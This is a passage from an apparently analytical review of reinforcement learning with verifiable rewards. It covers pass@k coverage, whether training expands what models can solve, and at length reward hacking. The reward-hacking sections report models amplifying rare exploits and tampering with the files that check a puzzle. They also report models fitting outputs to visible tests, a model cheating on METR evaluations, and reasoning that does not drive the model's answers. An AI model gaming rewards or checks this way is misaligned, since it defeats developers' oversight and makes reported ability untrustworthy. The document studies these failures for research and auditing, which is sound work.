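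The objective alone can't explain these differences. The two versions of max@k in the fourth and fifth rows have the same objective and differ only in how they reduce noise in the gradient, but their pass@128 scores are about five points apart. The leave-one-out version did worse at large k than plain GRPO, which doesn't optimise for large k.

The off-policy version also made three updates per batch, which helped plain GRPO too. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO's max@128 rose from 0.586 with one update per batch to 0.608 with three, compared with 0.616 for off-policy max@k and 0.598 for the starting model. The extra updates may therefore account for most of off-policy max@k's improvement over GRPO on that benchmark. On CodeContests they account for less than half. GRPO scored 0.688 there with one update and 0.701 with three, compared with 0.718 for off-policy max@k and 0.710 for the starting model.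 After four passes over the training data instead of one, plain GRPO with three updates per batch reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, higher than any of the specialised objectives after one pass, but its CodeContests score of 0.703 was still below the starting model's.

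## Can reinforcement learning solve problems that the base model does not?

Training can make a model able to solve some new problems and unable to solve others, so a fall in average pass@k doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report gains on problems that the base model failed to solve in hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the base model may have had a small chance of solving them, so for each result we have to ask whether it would have caught up with more samples.

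Some apparent gains would occur even without training. Suppose an unchanged model gets k attempts at a problem and then another k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first set fails and the second succeeds is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k), which averages over problems to pass@2k minus pass@k. If the failure rate falls as k^(−b), the second set solves a share 1 − 2^(−b) of the problems that the first set missed. The failure rates given earlier for Llama-3 70B, at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, imply shares of about 18 percent on MATH and 4 percent on CodeContests. A trained model's new solutions are evidence of learning only if they exceed this kind of baseline.

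### ProRL and MATH-Beyond

In their 2025 paper on ProRL, Liu, Diao and others made the best-known argument that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a much stronger model's reasoning. The graph-colouring task described earlier is one of the better cases for their claim, but even there the starting model nearly caught up when given 4,096 attempts. Training still reduced the number of samples needed per puzzle by about 4,000. Across all the questions that Wu and colleagues tested, the model lost the ability to solve several times as many questions after ProRL as it gained.

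Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built MATH-Beyond, a benchmark of problems that small open models miss. They began with 53,682 problems from two training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, and kept those with whole-number answers that a program can check reliably. They discarded every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To filter out wrong reference answers, they then kept only problems for which a stronger model, o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini, reached the same answer. Removing overlaps with standard benchmarks left 184 problems.

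Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of these problems from 21 models with at most 8 billion parameters. For 181 problems, at least one model found no correct answer, and for 41 problems, none of the 11 base models found one. Their benchmark, presented at ICLR in 2026, tests a trained model on the problems that its own starting model missed, again with 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Training | Missed by the starting model | Solved after training |
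|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

If the shares of 4 to 18 percent roughly hold here, the three smallest models scored no higher than an unchanged model might on a second set of answers. Those shares come from another model and other benchmarks, so the proper comparison would be a second set of 1,024 answers from each starting model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users of the benchmark to take that measurement, but their published comparison treats the starting models' scores as zero. A baseline of zero also prevents the benchmark from showing losses.

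DeepScaleR's training set is one of the benchmark's two sources, so the model was probably trained on some of these problems, yet it solved only 6 of 115. This is consistent with the earlier point that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

Skywork did better, possibly because its developers trained it at a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep its output varied. Its 21 percent is only a little above the range for a second draw. The two distilled models scored far higher. They differ from the others in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but they show that a network of this size can solve most of these problems once it has learned from a stronger model's reasoning. GPT-5 rated the problems as moderately difficult for people, with a median of 4 out of 10.

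### Following individual problems through training

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that falling averages hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem, for 140 steps, or about 20 passes over the data. Most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

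They attribute this to what they call overtraining. One correct answer in a group of eight suggests a success probability near 1/8, which would make pass@256 practically 1. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. The argument is a little too strong, because a problem with a success probability of 0.002 will occasionally produce a correct answer in a group of eight, and its pass@256 is only about 40 percent. But it probably holds for most of the problems concerned.

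The researchers tracked 976 held-out problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench to look for hidden gains. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts and missed the other 265.

| | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved, of the 265 | 70 | 38 |
| Newly solved with at least 2 correct answers in 256 | 27 | 17 |
| Newly solved with at least 5 correct answers in 256 | 3 | 3 |

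By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Chen and colleagues test whether the new solutions could be due to luck. If a problem's success probability hasn't changed and two sets of 256 attempts contain one correct answer between them, that answer falls in the second set half the time. With five correct answers, all five fall in the second set only 3 percent of the time. By this test, very few of the new solutions are convincing individually.

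The base model's pass@k curve gives a rough estimate of how many new solutions to expect from luck alone. When attempts doubled from 128 to 256, the base model gained 10.1 points on AIME, 4.3 on Minerva and 3.4 on OlympiadBench. If another doubling added as much, a second draw from the unchanged base model would solve about 38 of the 265 problems. That matches the number newly solved at the end of training and is a little over half the number after two passes. The early gain therefore looks partly real, but a second draw could account for all of the gain that remains at the end. Luck should produce about as many losses as gains, so the 152 losses are far too many to be due to chance.

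Answer format may also explain some of the early gain. The base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench is about 71 percent in the tracking counts but 78.5 percent in the paper's main results, which accept a correct answer in any box in the response. If the tracking used a stricter rule, some of the newly solved problems may be ones where the model had only learned where to put its answer.

Even where the early gains are real, a larger k would probably remove most of them. If reinforcement learning raises the success probability on a problem from 0.001 to 0.004 per attempt, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23 percent to 64 percent. That increase would often look like a new ability, but the base model would have about the same chance with roughly 1,000 attempts.

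### Learning from other problems

None of these 976 problems was in the training data, so the model never received a reward for any of them. Any improvement on them came from training on other problems, which changed parameters the model also uses for these. The earlier analysis of strategy choice includes an example of this transfer.

Composition is a special case of transfer. Suppose a problem requires four techniques in a row, and the base model carries out each one correctly 10 percent of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare for most training runs. But easier problems that need only one of the techniques produce a reward in about one attempt in ten. If training on those raises the success rate of each technique to 80 percent, the model will solve the four-part problem 41 percent of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving one.

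The example assumes that the model knows which techniques to combine and in what order. If it picks the right combination only once in 1,000 attempts, its success rate on the full problem is at most 0.1 percent, however well it performs each part. Practice on pairs of techniques might help with that choice even if practice on single techniques does not. A fair test would be to teach a model some separate operations, train it on pairs of them, and then try it on longer chains. The base model would also need a very large number of attempts at those chains, because a few hundred couldn't distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

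### Training only on failures

Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on groups where all eight answers were wrong. Surprisingly, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on groups with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of correct answers.

GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight failures. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so each update made the eight sampled answers less likely. Their lost probability has to go to other answers, and on average some of it goes to correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers must add up to one,

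p · (average of ∇log π over correct answers) + (1 − p) · (average of ∇log π over wrong answers) = 0.

Moving away from the average wrong answer is therefore the same as moving towards the average correct one, with weight p/(1 − p). A model can in principle learn from failures alone, but when p = 0.001 the weight is about 0.001, and the noise in any single update will be much larger than this signal.

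The rise in pass@256 could have simpler explanations. Making the most common wrong answers less likely increases the variety of outputs, which helps when a user draws 256 samples. The base model could also already solve many of the problems involved, given enough samples. For a problem with p = 0.05, it usually fails eight times in a row but is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

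The recommended method gives the most weight to groups with no correct answer, less to groups with one, two or three, and none to the rest. On the larger benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench), it raised pass@1 by 8.6 to 12.7 points but barely changed coverage, with pass@256 staying within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent in a single training run, a gain of three problems out of 30.

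Another 2026 paper, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, seems to contradict the idea that training on failures helps. After GRPO training on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, the model scored 65.0 percent on MATH-500 and 3.3 percent on AIME 2024. Training on all the problems instead produced scores of 72.2 and 10.0 percent.

Both results could hold at once, because the two experiments differ in method and in what they measure. GRPO updates the model on a hard problem only when a correct answer turns up, and rare correct answers often come from luck or a shortcut. In one case, the model earned its reward by writing "40" for a geometry problem with no reasoning. The second paper also reports single-attempt accuracy, which can fall while pass@256 rises.

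### Supplying the first correct answer

If the model never finds a correct answer, a developer can help it find its first one. The difficulty paper takes a problem that the model failed eight times, inserts the known answer, hides one of the numbers in the question, and asks for that number instead. The reversed problem uses the same mathematical relation but is often easier. Training on the reversed problems gave 26.5 percent accuracy on Minerva and 13.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 and 3.3 percent from training on the original hard problems. Both scores were also slightly higher than those from the full training set, although the difference on AIME was one problem.

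Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a teacher model to supply solutions to problems that the model being trained solves rarely, if at all. They sample up to 256 answers to each of 1,948 training problems and sort the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer takes. They choose between 20 and 43 of the problems that take more than 32 attempts or remain unsolved, and the teacher writes solutions to them. The model first learns to imitate these solutions and then trains with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. After three such rounds, each model has trained on between 60 and 103 teacher solutions.

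The table gives pass@256 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a starting model missed a test problem, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total number of misses fell to 350, which implies 38 cases in which a trained model missed a problem that its starting model had solved.

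A second draw from the base model is unlikely to explain a gain of 42 percent of the missed problems. A larger k might still explain it, since 256 failures on a problem show only that p, the base model's chance of solving it in one sample, is probably below 0.012. The comparison also leaves out a model that saw the teacher's solutions but had no reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of reinforcement learning. Even if the gains are real, they don't show that reinforcement learning finds new solutions unaided, because the teacher provided the first ones.

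The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2 percent of MATH-500 with one attempt, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. A tight limit on answer length could explain this, because it would cut off models that reason at length before they reach an answer. If that happened, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time. The paper's problem counts also don't entirely match its percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply that the starting model missed 53 test problems, but the reported count is 86.

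### A rise and a plateau at a trillion parameters

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They used no worked solutions from people or other models. In the first stage, they kept a weak KL penalty, replaced its reference model every 400 steps, and raised the limit on answer length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89.1 percent of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt.

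They also tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training has a short discovery phase followed by a long sharpening phase. The initial rise in pass@1024 differs from the experiments in which pass@k only fell, and resembles the early gains in the overtraining study.

The rise may come more from a general change in behaviour than from learning new mathematics. According to Tang and colleagues, the pretrained model rarely writes out step-by-step derivations. Training it to do so would improve its chances on many problems at once, including those for which it has never received a reward. Part of the reward was also for putting the answer in the required format, which an untrained model often fails to do. Either change could raise pass@1024 quickly and then add little more. The pretrained model might well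 match the later checkpoints if given more than 1,024 samples, or a prompt that demonstrates the format and step-by-step reasoning.

The plateau in pass@1024 is also ambiguous. A model that solves 89 percent of a benchmark on the first attempt will probably solve nearly all of it within 1,024 attempts, which leaves pass@1024 little room to rise. To show that the model had stopped learning to solve new problems, the researchers would need problems that it still fails after 1,024 attempts.

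Tang and colleagues call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" and write that reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique that was missing from the pretraining data. They don't test this by removing a technique from the data. They also trained the same pretrained 104-billion-parameter model in two ways. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 71 percent on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, while imitating solutions from the trillion-parameter model brought it to 86 percent. The smaller model was therefore able to learn better reasoning than it reached through its own sampling in those 5,200 steps.

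### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new abilities in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word that introduces a conclusion.

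The difficulty paper trained one on the activations of a model at the end of RLVR, then applied it unchanged to checkpoints of other models trained on easy, medium or hard problems. It gave each feature a score that is high when the feature is active mostly on words typical of reasoning, and counted the features whose score rose at only one difficulty level. It found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard, and interprets the last group as qualitatively new features associated with reasoning.

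But training on the hard problems also led to the worst test results. The features it strengthened included ones for filler words, the letters that label points in geometry and the code for subscripts. A rising score also doesn't show that the base model lacked a feature, which may already have been active in other places.

Evidence of this kind can't settle the question. A model may gain new features without becoming able to solve more problems, as in this case, and it could also solve new problems by using its existing features more reliably or in new combinations.

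### Why sharpening may be enough on long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model takes each step correctly half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model completes the task 82 percent of the time.

The base model already made each correct choice half the time, so training has added nothing new at any single step. But a fully correct answer, which was practically impossible before, is now routine. With 1,024 attempts, the base model has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so a pass@1024 comparison would count the task as newly solved. A larger k would remove the gap in principle, but the base model would need about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. "Sharpening" and "expansion" can therefore describe the same change, much as, in an earlier section, coverage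 could be good for each token and terrible for the whole answer.

Training couldn't start with rewards from the 20-step task alone, but it could start with shorter tasks of the same kind. The model solves a three-step task 12.5 percent of the time, so about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. If training on such tasks raises the success rate per step to 0.9, the model solves the 20-step task 12 percent of the time, which is often enough to train on that task's rewards. Training could then continue on progressively longer tasks without a teacher.

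The table shows how far this can go if the steps are equally hard and independent.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | about 10^−28 % | about 10^−149 % |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% | about 10^−21 % |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A model that is reliable over 20 steps can still fail almost every time over 500, so each increase in length requires more sharpening. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than the figures in the table.

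Sharpening also can't raise every step to 0.99. Some steps depend on a distinction that the model can't make, like the hidden clue in the graph task from the section on pretraining. If the usual choice is right nine times in ten and the model can't recognise the exceptions, the best it can do is always make the usual choice, which succeeds at a rate of 0.9. Other steps require an idea that the base model almost never produces. If 19 steps have a success rate of 0.99 and one has a rate of 0.001, the model completes the whole task 0.08 percent of the time, and more practice on the other 19 can raise that to 0.1 percent at most.

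## What does coverage imply for reward hacking during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely whether or not they deserve the reward. The coverage results therefore also apply to exploits, which are answers that score well without doing what the developer wanted. Training can easily find and amplify an exploit that the base model produces fairly often, but it may not find one that the base model almost never produces. Poor coverage of exploits helps the developer, but it is hard to measure, and training can change it.

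### The error bound for a trained model

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on proxy error from the section on best-of-N holds for any policy π, including one that a training run produces. With ε² again the proxy reward's mean squared error on the base model's own answers, and C the average coverage coefficient of π,

mean proxy error under π ≤ √(C·ε²).

With best-of-N, C can't exceed N. Reinforcement learning sets no such limit, and C changes with every update. A developer who tests a reward model on base-model answers learns ε² but not how large C will become during training.

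In the earlier example, the base model gives honest correct answers with probability 0.001 and an exploit with probability 0.00001. The proxy scores are 0.99 for honest answers, 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else.

| Policy | C | Bound on mean proxy error | Actual mean proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| Only honest answers | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Half honest answers, half exploit | 25,250 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
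| Only the exploit | 100,000 | 1.005 | 1 |

The proxy is almost perfect on the base model's answers but completely wrong once training has settled on the exploit. A large C makes a large error possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the second row, training also moved far from the base model, but only towards honest answers, so the error stayed small.

A KL penalty protects against this exploit only if it is strong compared with the exploit's proxy-reward advantage of 0.01. At the penalised optimum, the odds of the exploit against an honest answer are the base odds of 1 to 100 multiplied by exp(0.01/β). The optimal policy therefore gives the exploit 2.6 percent of the time with β = 0.01 and 99.5 percent of the time with β = 0.001.

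*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a real grader's errors growing during training. The experimenters trained models on medical questions using a weak automatic grader that credited items on a checklist, then compared its decisions with those of a stronger reference. Among items that had newly gained credit, the weak grader was wrong about 39 percent of the time at first. This error rate rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training for all three model sizes. The rate covers only newly credited items, so it isn't the mean error in the bound.

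### A million chances to find an exploit

A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, generates 1,024,000 answers. If an exploit has probability 0.00001 on every prompt, and training hasn't yet changed that, it appears about ten times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about 0.004 percent. When the other seven answers in its group score zero, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about +2.6, the same as it would give a lone correct answer.

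Suppose a model produces a reward-hacking exploit about once in 100,000 samples. Best-of-N with 1,000 draws on one prompt then has about a 1 percent chance of including the exploit. Because sampling doesn't change the model, the next prompt carries the same risk. In reinforcement learning, each time the exploit is sampled and rewarded, it becomes more likely in later batches. An exploit that works on any prompt has a further advantage, because rewards on all the prompts reinforce the same behaviour, while correct answers differ from prompt to prompt.

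Still, ten rewards may be too few. In the one-parameter calculation from an earlier section, raising a probability p to one half takes about 1/p steps, or 100,000 for this exploit. Real training updates can be larger or smaller, so experiments are needed to find out how many rewarded examples it takes.

### Starting rates and the speed of takeover

Prime Intellect, a company that sells model training, describes a simple test in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, which they changed for each run. They trained for 100 steps with batches of 128 answers.

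| Rewarded word | Share of answers with the word before training | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The data don't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that training can find any exploit whose probability isn't zero, however rare. The rarest word was still 160 times as common as the exploit in the example. All six percentages are rounded multiples of 1/640, which suggests samples of 640 answers. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, and its true rate could have been from 0.004 to 0.9 percent.

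Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, started from much lower exploit rates. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge, and looked for 14 known kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, the model gave one of these 19 times in 174,760 answers. No exploit took over in three control runs of 300 steps, or 76,800 answers each. This shows that rare exploits can be too slow to take over within a given training budget. It doesn't refute the claim that rarity only delays them, because one might have taken over in a longer run.

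To get takeovers they could study, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included the empty answers, each kind making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then calculated each kind's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

answers per step × the model's rate of giving the exploit × the judge's rate of accepting it.

An exploit's exposure is the expected number of answers per step that use it and that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that the model gives 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that the model gives 0.3 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7. In 12 of the main runs, an exploit's share of test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there. The first exploit to do so had the highest exposure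 in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

Each of these exploits had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it became common. By that standard, the ten appearances in the example would be too few. But at its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared only about 20 times in the whole run, and it still reached nearly half of all answers. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

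In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took over only on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, most answers in a group earn the reward, so an accepted exploit gets only a small advantage. On hard problems, that advantage was about 2.6 times as large. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could account for some of the contrast. Prime Intellect found something similar with a second task, in which the answer also had to meet visible requirements. The model adopted the secret word after 38 steps when the requirements were practically impossible to meet, and after 77 when it could gradually improve on them. Poor coverage of correct answers is therefore a risk factor for reward hacking, because an exploit gets a larger advantage when few other answers are rewarded.

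### Why the starting rate is not enough to predict timing

Exposure ranks the exploits within one run, where the training settings are the same, but comparing different runs is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs with more than 19.3 million answers, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. They deliberately left a loophole in each of two environments and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited it. A model that exploited the loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that exploited it less often.

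The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt all affected when the exploit took over. Drawing more answers per prompt could make this happen earlier, partly because the model then had more chances to find the exploit at each step. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier takeover than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

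The researchers built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other answers on each problem, and fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. For eight training recipes on the larger model, it predicted the median takeover step with an average error of 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5 percent. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold, in which case the researchers recorded the last step. Excluding that recipe raises the averages to 12.9 and 26.9 percent, so the simulator is still much more accurate. But it needs reference runs in which the exploit has already appeared, so it can't be used to warn of an unknown exploit.

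### Exploits that enter through fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also earn the training reward by tampering with the files that define and check the puzzle. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper and the other six got better at the puzzle.

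The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) that passed by tampering. The fine-tuned models still almost never tampered, but reinforcement learning then raised the tampering rate to over 96 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed the tampered solutions before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, tampering stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78 percent. A small number of tampered examples doesn't always have this effect, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered even after the contaminated fine-tuning.

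The reward hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that passed the visible tests by fitting their outputs to those tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. A language model identified these cases, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, but the increases are large. The exploit on HumanEval was also of a different kind from the one that training had rewarded.

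Text that discusses exploits without demonstrating them can also affect reward hacking. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments in which training on such documents could increase or decrease how often a model exploited its rewards.

Comparisons of larger models suggest the same conclusion but have weaker controls. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 12 to 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks. The two models share a pretrained base, and only R1-Zero's post-training was mainly reinforcement learning, but their post-training also differs in other ways.

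To try to produce reward hacking, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. According to its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

When an exploit takes over, it can displace abilities that training had just improved. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed set of tests. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent as the exploit rate approached 65 percent. The curves resemble those of best-of-N as N grows, but drawing fewer samples would not undo the damage here because training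 had changed the model itself.

### What an answer-only check leaves unrewarded

A reward can score every answer correctly and still omit something the developer wants. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward useful or readable reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how RLVR changes the reasoning on 40 kinds of generated puzzle.

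The first measure, causal importance, cuts off the written reasoning at each point and makes the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer is the same at every cut, the reasoning had no effect on that answer and the score is zero. The second measure, sufficiency, deletes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times.

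During RLVR training of Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both counts are close to half, so the results show no general decline, but higher accuracy didn't reliably bring better reasoning. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The final scores also depended partly on the starting model, with correlations between starting and final scores of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

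On the tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer directly produced similar or better accuracy. The model didn't need written reasoning on those tasks, so rewarding correct answers gave it no incentive to write reasoning that affected them. This is a problem for someone who reads the reasoning to find out how the model reached its answers, though not for someone who wants only the answers.

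Yu and colleagues improved both scores by fine-tuning on a small set of good worked examples before RLVR. Adding the two measures to the reward also improved both scores and kept accuracy about the same. But these measures are also proxies. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning can count as sufficient even when steps are missing, so training heavily on that score could create a new gap between the reward and what they want.

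### How counting exploits changes a measured ability

How evaluators score exploits can affect the result more than anything else. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

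| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

R&D World gives all three figures and quotes METR as saying that none is a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the attempts that used the exploit removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the exploit had not been available.

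These figures don't show how reinforcement learning changed the model, because METR did not test a version from before that training. But the same scoring problem affects comparisons of pass@k before and after training. If training makes an exploit more common and the checker accepts it, the trained model will appear to solve problems that the base model couldn't.

### Can sampling before training reveal exploits?

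A developer could draw many answers from the starting model, score them with the planned reward, and have people or a stronger checker examine the high-scoring ones. In the example, 300,000 draws would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one exploit, along with about 300 honest answers. The training run would generate more than three times as many answers, and sampling requires no updates to the model.

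Far fewer draws are enough to find the exploits that would take over quickly. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold within 300 steps. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that takes hold in that time must therefore appear in at least 0.75 percent of the model's answers, so it should appear about 30 times in 4,000 draws. The researchers used 4,000 draws to predict which exploit would come first. In six later runs with two kinds of exploit each, they recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct.

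Finding the most likely exploit doesn't make the reward safe, however. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule blocking the exploit that had originally taken over, another exploit took over only 10 and 20 steps later, respectively, than the first had. Their detectors also cover only 14 known patterns, so the audit will count an exploit that nobody recognises as a correct answer, just as the reward does.

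### Does finding none mean that training will find none?

If a developer samples n answers and finds no exploit, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of an exploit is below about 3/n per answer. Finding none in 10,000 answers still allows a probability of 0.0003, and at that rate a training run of 1,024,000 answers would contain about 300 exploits. An audit as large as the training run isn't conclusive either. If an exploit appears once per million answers on average, an audit of a million answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a training run of the same size then has a 63 percent chance of finding it.

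These calculations assume that training does not change the exploit's probability. If training can produce correct answers that never appeared in the base model's samples, it can produce new exploits too. Suppose an exploit requires four ordinary actions in a row, and the base model takes each one 1 percent of the time. The full sequence has a probability of one in 100 million, so an audit of a million answers would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If training on legitimate tasks raises the probability of each action to 50 percent, the exploit will appear in about 6 percent of answers. With 1,024 answers per training step, that is about 64 exploits per step, even if no exploit was rewarded earlier in training.

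In a separate experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some kinds of exploit and tested it on others. At the early checkpoints, four of the test kinds never appeared in 64 attempts at each problem. By the last checkpoint, the model exploited these problems 44 percent of the time. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on successful exploits, so ordinary reinforcement learning might not have the same effect.

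Lyu and colleagues saw a milder version under reinforcement learning. They designed four runs so that the exploit the model produced most often was not the one the judge accepted most often. In three of them, a second exploit had replaced the first by step 300. Its exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any exploit that came first in the main runs. Once most responses in each group used the first exploit, only something the judge accepted more often could earn an above-average reward. An audit before training could have found the second exploit but would have ranked it as a lesser risk than the first.

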